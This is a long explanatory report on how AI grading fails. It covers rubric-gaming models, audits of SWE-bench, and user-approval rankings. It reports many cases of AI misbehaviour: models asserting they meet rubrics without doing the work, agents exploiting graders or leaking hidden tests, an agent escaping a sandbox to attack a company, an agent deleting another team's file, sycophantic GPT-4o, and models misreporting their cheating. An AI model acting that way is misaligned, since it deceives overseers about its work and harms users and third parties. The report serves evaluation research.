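Some models learn to say that they have met the rubric. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found this in a model they had first trained to imitate a larger model's answers. The larger model had been given the rubric and told to maximise the score. The researchers then trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning on science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

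After 600 rounds, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the model's replies for mentioning the rubric or praising their own correctness. One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The model replied that it had presented the derivation and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The part of the reply that Wang and colleagues print contains no derivation, but the judge gave the reply full marks. Another model's reply, which included formulas, scored 0.648.

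The team then had the same judge regrade the flagged replies and told it not to give credit for such claims alone. The first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other model's barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889. Because the judge and the replies stayed the same, this is strong evidence that about half of the first model's score came from grader error.

Before reinforcement learning, the second model wrote its own replies while the larger model, which could see the rubric, gave probabilities for each next word. The smaller model learned from those probabilities and never copied a complete answer written to please a judge. Only 1.7% of its replies were flagged. The method needs a stronger model and extra computation, and it remains uncertain why it did better. When the team removed the first method's instruction to maximise the score, that model found a different way to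 game the grading, writing outlines that earned credit without the required content.

For their final comparisons, Wang and colleagues made the judge quote the passage that supported each verdict on content, then checked that the passage appeared in the reply. This should catch a reply that only claims to contain a derivation, because the judge would have no derivation to quote. But the team used the rule only for measurement, not as a reward, and didn't separate the effect of quoting from the effect of the instruction to ignore claims. Requiring quotes also doesn't make the judge check accuracy, since it can quote a passage that gives the wrong dose.

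### Rules for writing and testing a standard

Developers should group requirements that are of little use without each other, then weight each group by its importance. In the medical experiment, grouping helped, but tripling the weight of critical criteria while still summing the scores did not. Setting a group's weight by adding up its old points can distort its importance. In the car accident rubric, this gave the possible causes twice the weight of the emergency. The ResearchQA result favours keeping the sum for tasks where readers want a complete list.

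It also pays to edit some answers before training and see how the score responds. The ProRubric team did this with the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. The table gives the average change in reward, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups, original wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
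| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The summed score rose with name-dropping and hardly changed when an answer included a dangerous recommendation. This pattern predicted the trained model's behaviour well. Even ProRubric deducted only 2.2 points when an answer lost its key advice, so a developer who ran this test would know the standard still needed work.

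A rubric that rewards many additions also needs a criterion against irrelevant ones. The same team added one that required a reply to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 under the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric, with no loss of coverage. Part of that gain came from training on a criterion that resembles the physicians' held-out criteria used for testing. The training judge also applied the new criterion badly, and when DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the judge's "not met" verdicts on answers with nothing but added detail, it rejected about two thirds of those verdicts.

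Criteria should specify what information a reply must give and leave the wording and layout open. One rubric in Yang and colleagues' experiments grades an answer about the usual age for nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in small children. The answer must include the phrase "ligament laxity", use each of two synonyms for the injury at least twice, and have a section called "Upper Age Limit". It must also be brief. Such criteria reward the kind of template that the models in those experiments ended up writing, with repeated headings and placeholder lists. Nobody has tested how much removing these criteria would help.

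Checks on held-out criteria need to start early. When the ProRubric team repeated the weighted-sum runs and saved checkpoints, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 rounds. A developer who checked only at the end would have had no good checkpoint to return to. The judge for these checks should come from a different model family than the training judge, because Doubao-lite detected little of the fall.

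Finally, developers can regrade a sample of the trained model's replies after telling the judge to ignore any claim that a reply meets the requirements. This takes one extra sentence in the judge's instructions and no new training. A large drop in score, like the one from 0.830 to 0.404, means the model has been earning points by claiming to meet requirements that its answers didn't meet.

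## Audits of tests already in use

Most developers measure their models with tests that somebody else wrote, and they often learn about a test's faults only after its scores have appeared in product launches and on leaderboards. In an audit, experts reread the tasks in a test that is already in use, check its answer keys or scoring code, and regrade some of the answers.

The best-documented audits cover coding tests. The person who decides what a test checks can leave out a requirement or demand something irrelevant, just as a rubric writer can, even though the test looks more objective because a program usually gives the same verdict every time.

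### How SWE-bench grades a bug fix

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from problems in open-source software that were reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and then fixed by a developer. An AI agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, then writes its own change, called a patch. A program grades the patch with two sets of tests that the agent never sees, and the patch must pass both. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is gone. The second set passes before and after the developer's fix, and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

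The developers who made the original fixes wrote most of the hidden tests. They wanted to confirm that their own fixes worked, and had no reason to make sure that every other good fix would pass. To address this problem, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks in 2024 and kept the 500 that seemed sound. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

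By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

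The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the fix. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

One task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original developer chose and that isn't in the task description. An agent that solves the problem but names the function differently fails. Another task comes from a fix for three separate problems in a mathematical function. Its tests cover all three problems, although its description covers only one.

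OpenAI chose tasks that a model had failed, so the 59.4% figure is not the error rate of the whole test. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the 500. If the reviewers were right, 16% is a minimum, because they did not examine 362 of the tasks. The page *SWE-bench Verified* from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs such tests independently, gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% and now labels the test "Flawed".

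As models improve, errors in the test also account for a larger share of their failures. Suppose 80 of the 500 tasks reject every correct patch. A model that can solve half of the other 420 will fail 290 tasks, 28% of them because of errors in the test. A model that can solve 95% of those 420 will fail 101 tasks, 79% of them because of errors in the test. Such a test may still separate weak models from strong ones, but it ranks the strongest poorly.

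Auditing only failures also tends to miss tests that are too weak. A weak test accepts wrong patches, so the task looks solved and is unlikely to enter the sample.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) estimates how common overly strict tests are across all 500 tasks by having two language models read each task's description and hidden tests. It counts a task as too strict only if both models flagged it. On tasks whose status was already known from earlier reviews and results, both models flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the sound ones.

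The pair flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified. It flagged 85% of those that none of the top 30 submissions had solved and 5% of those that at least 90% had solved. The usual correction for a judge's mistakes leaves the overall estimate at about 23%. However, the known tasks were clear cases, and the models probably make more mistakes on borderline ones.

OpenAI also found that leading models from three companies had seen some of the tasks or fixes in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that the developers had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 of the software. A model that saw the original fix in training can therefore pass a test that rejects an equally good fix by a model that didn't.

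OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, which often need changes to several files. Its makers tried to avoid unfair tests by adding requirements to each problem description. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the company's recommendation of the benchmark, made five months earlier.

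The audit began with an automatic filter, which examined the instructions, the tests and several models' attempts. It flagged 286 tasks, and OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways:

1. AI agents investigated each task several times. They could read the surrounding code and run the tests, which helped them tell a missing requirement from one that a programmer could work out. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731.
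2. Five software engineers examined each task and formed their own judgement before they saw the filter's analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

The reviews differed most over weak tests. The engineers named them as the most common problem for 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. Both reviews began with the same 286 tasks, so neither could find faults the filter had missed, and the true rate could be higher than either figure.

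OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds. In the table below, the first example is from Verified, and the others are Pro tasks described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026).

| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tests are too strict | The tests import a function by a name that only the original developer would know to use | Rejects correct patches |
| Description omits a requirement | A program that lists Mac applications must report "Sample", but the instructions don't say to remove ".app" from "Sample.app" | Rejects correct patches |
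| Tests are too weak | A task asks for a cache, which stores data for later use, but the tests check only how it handles errors, so a cache that stores nothing passes | Accepts incomplete patches |
| Description is misleading | The instructions say that a function will receive one type of object, but the test gives it another | Rejects correct patches |

Medical rubrics have similar defects, but researchers can often prove that a coding test is faulty by running a correct patch that fails it or an incomplete patch that passes.

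### Checks by people outside OpenAI

OpenAI sells coding models, and customers use these tests to compare them with other companies' models. Anthropic's models led Verified for most of its history, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, so OpenAI could benefit from discrediting it. But OpenAI had created Verified and recommended Pro, so in both audits it was also admitting its own mistakes.

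Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired or removed 480 of Pro's 731 tasks, or 66%, even though Scale AI built Pro and had more reason to defend it. That figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 247 of the 480 tasks mainly had problems in the grading software or the environment where the code runs. The faults that most resemble OpenAI's four kinds account for 190 tasks, or 26% of the total. This is close to OpenAI's estimate, although some of the repairs were short clarifications that may not have changed any grades.

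The software problems were grader errors, since even good tests give wrong scores if the program that runs them fails. In 47 tasks, the program that read the test results assigned some tests to the wrong file and dropped some failures. In 44 runs, the grading program couldn't install the hidden tests because the agent had edited a file that the tests also changed.

Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the faults that earlier audits had flagged. They rejected the flags on 45 of 200 tasks, so relying on AI auditors alone would have led to needless changes. When the instructions were at fault, the engineers corrected them and left the tests alone. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then had to solve the task from the corrected instructions. No system had solved the "Sample.app" task before its repair, but all five that attempted it afterwards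 succeeded.

On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, and the weakest of 11 systems scored 87.2%. The original fixes were public before these models were released, so memorization may explain part of those scores.

Aggarwal and Hu measured more directly how often patches fail because tests are too strict. They had a model loosen the unstated requirements in the tests for the flagged Verified tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix itself, and 61% passed. Because loosening any test lets more patches pass, they also had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, as a comparison. On those tasks, 29% of the failed patches passed.

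If all the newly passing patches on flagged tasks were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks out of 500, and 28 of the 30 would change rank. These gains are upper limits, because a patch may be wrong in the part that the looser test no longer checks.

Verified also accepts some incorrect patches. Aggarwal and Hu cite *SWE-ABS*, a study in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions. A developer who repaired only the tests that reject correct patches would leave in place the errors that inflate scores.

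### Whether a project would accept the code

Even correct tests cover only part of what makes a patch useful, because a project's developers also need code they can read, maintain and document. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's code. None of the four passing patches included adequate tests, and three had poor or missing documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing patch, while the original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to write theirs.

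That study was small, and METR's own staff did the reviewing. In 2026, METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the projects in Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, even though all of them had been accepted before. METR therefore expressed each model's acceptance rate as a share of 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests still weren't acceptable. On average, the models' test scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates.

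Some of the rejected patches only had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the reported problem, so the tests had missed real faults. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't do better. The models had one attempt at each task, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have changed.

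One of METR's results seems to conflict with the audits of strict tests. The maintainers also read 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found acceptable patches for only one task. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%. The maintainers judged whether they would merge a patch, a higher standard than whether it works. METR's older models probably also made more real mistakes, while Aggarwal and Hu's 61% applies to failures by the strongest submissions on tasks already flagged as too strict.

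### High scores without solutions

An agent may also be able to raise its score by interfering with the grading. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built to exploit eight widely used tests of AI agents. It scored about 100% on six of them, 98% on a seventh and 73% on the last, without solving any of the tasks.

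The researchers blamed poor isolation between the agents and the systems that grade them. Their agent was designed to find such weaknesses, so its scores don't show that any published result is false or that ordinary models cheat unprompted. But a high score alone doesn't rule out cheating. Dan and colleagues now copy each agent's patch into a fresh environment before grading it, so the agent's other changes can't affect the result.

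### How the set-up changes the score

Two organisations can get different scores for the same model on the same tasks, partly because they use different scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that runs an agent and gives it tools for reading and editing files. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Both differences are larger than the six-point rise in the best score before OpenAI's audit.

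Organisations don't always run the same tasks either. OpenAI used 477 of Verified's 500 tasks for o3 because of technical problems, and Epoch AI uses 484. Leaving out a few tasks usually makes little difference, but the rest of the set-up can matter a lot. Epoch AI reported on its SWE-bench Verified page that scores improved significantly when it upgraded its scaffold, environments and limits on text length in February 2026.

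The company that hosts a model can affect its score even more than the scaffold does. The open model GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on the science exam GPQA Diamond through some hosts and less than 40% through others, according to a chart in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some hosts returned errors or cut answers short, and Epoch AI counted those replies as wrong, so the low scores reflect faulty service more than the model's knowledge of science.

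Other differences may be due to chance. Epoch AI tried several prompts and settings with another open model on the same exam and got scores between 74% and 80%. It found that the differences weren't statistically significant, though The Decoder lists this range among the effects of set-up. The exam has only 198 questions, so the margin of error on a single score in that range is about six points either way.

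### Audits beyond coding

*Veritas* (2026) audits MCP-Atlas, a test of AI agents in which one language model judges every task. On 72 of 500 tasks, the judge changed its verdict when given the same input again. On 47, it rejected a correct answer after a change of wording. The paper also audits DeepSWE, a coding test graded by programs. On 36 of its 106 tasks, the programs gave full marks to a reference solution with one piece missing.

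In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for weaknesses in how researchers design tests for language models. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 papers, published between 2018 and 2024, that introduced such tests. They asked whether each paper defined what its test was meant to measure, chose suitable tasks and gave evidence for its claims. They didn't recheck individual tasks, so their results don't estimate how many answer keys are wrong.

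About 78% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% gave evidence that the test measured what its makers claimed. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. In 39% of the papers, researchers chose at least some tasks because they were readily available, which can make a test unrepresentative. For example, an exam written for people without calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score on it may not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

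The review's exact percentages are uncertain, because when two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement across the categorical questions averaged 0.52 on a scale similar to kappa. But some shortcomings are so common that this uncertainty matters little. Only 16% of the reviewed papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when they compared models, so readers of most of the papers couldn't tell whether a gap of a few points was more than chance.

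## Gaming and misjudgement seen in real models, products and rankings

People discovered some grading failures only after a company had released a model or published a ranking. These cases prove that such failures can happen outside experiments, and often show why people missed them. But the public hears only about failures that somebody noticed and chose to describe, so the cases can't show how common the failures are.

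### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder.

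According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several reward signals in training, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this change and several others together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

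Each change had looked beneficial by itself. An invented example shows how that can happen. A user plans to spend her savings on a poor business idea. The main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. The combined reward depends on how much weight the ratings carry:

| Weight of users' ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
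| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

If the weight starts at 20% and two changes each add ten percentage points, the honest reply still scores higher after either change alone, but training favours flattery after both.

OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't stop the update. Results generally looked good on its standard behaviour tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users trying the new model with those of other users. But those reactions included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had served as a reward, so a model that had learned to please raters could score well on both the reward and the A/B test. Some staff who tested the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and its published principles discourage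 it. OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

User approval failed as a grading standard for GPT-4o, because liking a reply doesn't show whether its advice will serve the user well. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, quoted in the ​post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its forum, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The users who clicked thumbs-up made no grading error, since the button only records whether they liked the reply. OpenAI's decision-makers also failed, because they gave too little weight to a warning from their own testers.

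OpenAI's account of its own decisions is credible, partly because it embarrasses the company. Its explanation of the cause is less certain, because OpenAI called it an early assessment and the post doesn't compare models trained with and without the new reward.

OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block releases over problems with deception or personality, for example, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It planned trials with volunteers before some releases and said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

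### Private entries on Chatbot Arena

User approval also determines the ranking on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two unnamed models' replies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the site's data, found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model at once and didn't have to reveal the ones they dropped. It counted 43 private versions from Meta, 27 on the main ranking and 16 on the ranking for models that process images.

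A company that tests many versions of a model can publish a higher score even if all of them are equally good. Suppose each version's score has a standard error of 10 points because of chance in which visitors vote and on which questions. The best of 27 equal versions will score about 20 points too high on average, while a company that enters only one version gets no such advantage. Rescoring the winning version using only new votes would remove the advantage.

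If the versions differ in tone or length, the company can also pick the one that voters like most, whether or not its answers are more accurate. New votes wouldn't remove this second advantage.

In April 2025, Meta advertised a high Chatbot Arena ranking for an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick, which differed from the version people could download. LMArena, which runs the ranking, updated its policy and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to appeal to voters. The downloadable version later ranked far lower.

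LMArena disputed the criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. It replied that every company is free to submit more models, so a company that submits fewer isn't treated unfairly. But equal permission doesn't make the scores comparable. A company that publishes the best of 27 results still gets a larger bonus from luck than one that publishes its only result. (Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking.)

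The voters did what the site asked. The operator was at fault for letting companies choose which result to publish, and Meta for promoting one model with another's rank. Voters' preferences were also an incomplete standard, because a voter can prefer a reply without checking whether it is true.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR summarises an agent's ability with a 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours means the agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent can keep running, as eWeek explains in *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

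In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which depended on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

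METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) had described models exploiting METR's scoring code a year earlier.

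Any rule for scoring runs in which a model cheated depends on an assumption about what the model could have done honestly. If cheating counts as failure, the score is too low for a model that could have solved the task without the shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs makes the estimate too high if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, because this removes tasks it would have failed.

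Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that take people 16 hours each. It solves three honestly, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if METR discards those runs and 60% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is therefore above 16 hours only if cheating counts as success.

Changed verdicts can affect the estimate much more than the success rate. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the results and finding the task length at which success falls to 50%. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 tasks, and the longest take people about a day. An estimate of 71 or 270 hours extends the curve far beyond any task the model attempted, so a few changed verdicts on long tasks can shift it substantially. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several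 of the long tasks.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, and under that rule the top of the confidence interval is eight times the bottom. Counting cheating as success multiplies the estimate by about 24. More runs of the same tasks would narrow the interval, but they couldn't show which rule is right. Closing the loopholes and testing the model again would help more, because the rule would affect fewer runs. The result also depends on how well METR detects cheating, since any cheating it misses can count as a success.

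The choice of rule also affects how Sol compares with other models. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

The grading programs accepted work that broke the rules of the tasks. METR's staff caught the problem, published all three estimates and relied on none of them. They concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that Sol's abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. OpenAI supplied some of those results and had to approve METR's post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that depended on private information.

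### Two trackers of cheating

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents were looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety released CheatBench in September, and the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December. Both compare how often different models cheat.

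*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and the tracker give very different rates for the same models. The tracker's range for GPT-6 Astra comes from a Gray Swan press release (2026), which reports only that five models scored within that range. Faisal gives the tracker's other rates.

| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | Between 0.7% and 9.5% |
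| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

One reason is that they test different behaviour. Most CheatBench tasks imply that the agent should do its own work, but include a planted clue that leads to somebody else's answer. In one task, a manager wants to assess the agent's skill at designing proteins, and an old log reveals where a colleague's designs are. After the checker had rejected seven of its designs, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at the colleague's work, then opened the file in its next step. Gray Swan's 25 scenarios also include agents that reach a goal in a harmful way. One agent, asked to free space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was using.

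Some CheatBench tasks also put unusual pressure on agents, because honest work can't pass. The checker for the protein task accepts only the planted designs. In another task, the agent counts the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, but the checker rejects the correct count and accepts an unrelated eight-digit number. In ordinary use, an agent would face such a checker only if somebody had made a mistake, as with the coding tests that reject correct patches.

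CheatBench's results also depend on how it averages them. It weights ten task categories equally, and Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of them. In mathematical research, however, it opened a planted archive supposedly containing a proof in 62% of runs. Without that category, the model's average would fall from 11.2% to 5.6%, which is inside Gray Swan's 95% confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

The wording of the instructions can change a rate even more. Phan and colleagues repeated the tasks with one sentence added to the prompt:

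| Sentence added | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 46.0% | 36.7% | 74.9% |
| "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work." | 4.2% | 16.3% | 22.0% | 79.6% |
| "Don't cheat!" | 2.8% | 13.1% | 17.0% | 58.9% |

If Gray Swan's scenarios have more explicit rules, that alone could explain Astra's lower rate. Phan and colleagues leave their rules implicit because people rarely list every forbidden shortcut when they assign work.

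The scaffold also affects how often a model cheats. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of runs with its own scaffold and 96.6% with a general one, averaged over the categories that use a scaffold. Astra's average hardly changed, but its rate fell from 90% to 50% in mathematics and rose from 25% to 57.5% in board games.

Researchers built the opportunities to cheat in both trackers, so neither shows that a grader has failed in ordinary use. The more likely failure is that a buyer treats one percentage as a measure of honesty. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* calls Opus 5.5 the most trustworthy model because of its 11% on CheatBench. That description would mislead a mathematician who wanted independent proofs. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the planned opportunities to cheat.

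Comparisons between models also go out of date quickly. In late September, Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported that the lowest cheating rate of any model on CheatBench was 48.2%. It fell to 11.2% after the researchers added Opus 5.5.

### How often models cheat on tests

To estimate how common cheating is, auditors have to choose a set of runs in advance and check all of them, including those that look successful. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on 475 cybersecurity runs each. All five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of its runs, only seven fewer runs than GPT-5.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

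Other estimates of cheating in cybersecurity tests vary far more. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, cites an audit by NIST, the American standards agency, that found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. His own study, for the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs.

Part of the gap comes from what each percentage counts. In the Dreadnode study, models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. The 15.4-point difference is 37.1% of the successes but 15.4% of all runs. Even 15.4% is about 50 times the NIST figure, so the models, the tasks or the definition of cheating must account for most of the gap. An agent that searches the web for a published solution may be cheating or doing ordinary research, depending on what its instructions allow. When Kouremetis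 used stricter prompts that forbade such shortcuts, the share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

A developer therefore can't apply the cheating rate from someone else's test to its own product. It has to define cheating for its own tasks and read a random sample of its logs. Asking the model whether it cheated is a poor substitute, because the models in the AI Security Institute's study both admitted their cheating and called it wrong less than half the time.

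## Whether and why organisations underinvest in grading

An organisation underinvests in grading if another hour or dollar spent on its graders would return more than the same hour or dollar spent on raising scores or building products. Its total spending on grading isn't enough to show whether it does. An organisation that spends little may have little to gain from spending more, while one that buys thousands of rubrics may still underinvest if it never checks whether higher scores mean better answers.

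Who gets the return also matters. Suppose a developer could spend $50,000 on finding faults in its health rubric, and its other projects return about what they cost. If the check would save the developer $80,000 in wasted training, skipping it is a mistake that leaves the developer worse off. If it would save the developer $30,000 and save patients and other companies $200,000, the developer comes out $20,000 ahead by skipping it, at a much larger loss to the others. Better information could correct the mistake in the first case, but in the second, somebody else has to pay for the check or require it.

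### What practitioners report

For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on existing language models, between February and May 2025. Ten said they had to lobby inside their organisations for resources or recognition for evaluation. One said that in an early project, tests with users mattered only if they helped the project win more funding. Twelve started with informal "vibe checks", trying the product and relying on their impressions. Some teams launched without any evaluation.

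Van der Maden and colleagues also summarise two earlier surveys. In one, conducted at Microsoft with 332 responses, only 36.3% reported proper evaluation mechanisms and 46.5% reported choosing metrics ad hoc. The other covered 61 people, mostly academics, who evaluated computer-generated text before chatbots became popular. Of these, 77% did so mainly to report results in papers rather than to decide whether to release something.

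These studies show that evaluation often lacks support, but they are weak evidence of underinvestment. People who do a job usually think it deserves more resources, and none of the studies measured what another hour of evaluation would have achieved.

One finding suggests that more testing would sometimes help little. Seventeen of the 19 people interviewed had trouble turning results into improvements. One team gave its chatbot to a tester who found it patronising, but the team couldn't tell whether to change the instructions, the chatbot's persona or the length of its replies. Another team measured whether answers were based on the customer's documents, but had no plan for what to do if the score was 0.5. Both teams would probably gain more from a grader that showed which part of the product had failed than from grading another hundred answers.

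For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety tests, which measure harmful behaviour such as biased or toxic replies. Four had never updated their tests after publication and had no plans to, mainly because updates took too much time and money for too little benefit. One of the four had intended to improve his test but lost the incentive because he couldn't find out whether anybody used it. The fifth gave each of his datasets an estimated expiry date and treated new questions as a regular cost.

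The five interviewees can't represent the whole field, and the researchers found them mainly through their own contacts and social media. But the interviews show how a test can decay even when its author knows it needs work. The interviewees who worked in industry didn't use published safety tests to evaluate their companies' products. They relied on private methods, such as deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour and reviewing user logs.

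*Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, a 2025 interview study about harms such as stereotyping, found that practical and institutional barriers keep practitioners from using even good tests. Spending more on new tests won't help if nobody has the time or authority to use them.

### What the money and staffing figures show

A researcher would need to know how much developers spend on graders and on training to compare the returns. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes a shared collection of test results, reports that evaluation costs are still underreported and hard to infer. It conservatively estimates that repeating the runs in that collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. That estimate covers running the tests, but not writing the criteria or checking the judges.

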